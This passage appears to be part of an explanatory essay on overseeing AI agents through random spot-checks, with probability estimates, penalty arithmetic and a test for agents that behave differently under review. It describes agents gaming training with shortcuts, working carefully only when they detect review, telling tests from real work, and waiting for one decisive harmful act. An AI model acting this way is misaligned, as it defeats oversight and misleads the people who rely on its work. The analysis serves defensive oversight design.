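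*low vs high stakes alignment*, an informal note on the post, considers whether a harm that requires 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself, could count as low-stakes if people treated meeting any precondition as harmful. If reviewers check a random 10% of steps, the chance that all 100 preconditions escape review is about one in 38,000. But a reviewer who doesn't recognise these harmless-looking steps as preconditions will pass every one she checks. With only three preconditions, all of them escape review 73% of the time, even if she would recognise each one.

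A reviewer of Christiano's post later argued that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, and that most remaining scenarios of AI disaster involve abrupt, irreversible acts by a system that hides its aims. The reviewer offered no experiment to support this. Even if the reviewer is right, a company would still need to show that its own agent's work is low-stakes. The approver's database plan is not low-stakes as long as step 612 can run without a backup.

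### Whether an AI system can be deterred

The contractor skips fewer checks because he expects to lose money if he is caught. An AI agent has no wages, and it may not remember a penalty from an earlier job. A company can still discourage shortcuts in two ways that don't depend on the agent being afraid.

Training can make a shortcut unprofitable, as the penalty does for the contractor. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 10% of steps, and a shortcut raises the agent's training score by one point unless it is caught. If she recognises every shortcut she reads, a penalty below nine points still leaves the shortcut scoring better on average, and training will tend to reinforce it. Developers, unlike a tax authority, can set the penalty as high as they like, but a higher penalty makes false alarms more damaging. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the shortcuts she reads and wrongly marks 2%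 of the honest steps, the penalty has to be nearly 12 points, and honest steps sometimes incur it.

A company can also tell the agent that someone will check a random share of its steps. This could make the agent more careful, since what an AI system reads about its situation can change how carefully it works. Lijo's AI reviewer, for example, checked much less when its instructions gave a lower error rate. But the agent could also become less careful if it concludes that someone else will catch its mistakes, so the effect needs to be tested for each system.

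Random checks deter the people around the agent in the ordinary sense. If a team has to review a rejected plan in full, it has a good reason to read its agent's work before submitting it.

If an agent works carefully when it expects review and carelessly when it doesn't, the quality of its reviewed work doesn't show the quality of the rest, however many steps the approver checks. Training on the reviewed steps can make this worse, because the agent may learn to be careful only where it recognises signs of review.

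Drawing the sample after the work is finished removes some of the signs that a step will be checked, because nobody has chosen the steps while the agent is working. The agent may still be able to tell a test from real work, so the sample should come from real work. It may also notice which kinds of step are never checked, such as those in a system the reviewer can't open, so every step needs some chance of being checked.

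The approver can test for the difference by telling the agent that she will review some jobs, assigning others without mentioning review, and then checking random steps from both groups. If she checks 300 steps from each group and finds flaws in 2% of those from the announced jobs and 5% of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. The 600 checks would take her 50 hours, and detecting a smaller gap would take longer.

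This comparison can reveal a general tendency to cut corners, but not an agent that does every ordinary step well, whether or not it expects review, and would misbehave only once, when a single act was enough. Every step she sampled from such an agent before then would be good, so her measurements would show no problem and the training would have nothing to correct.
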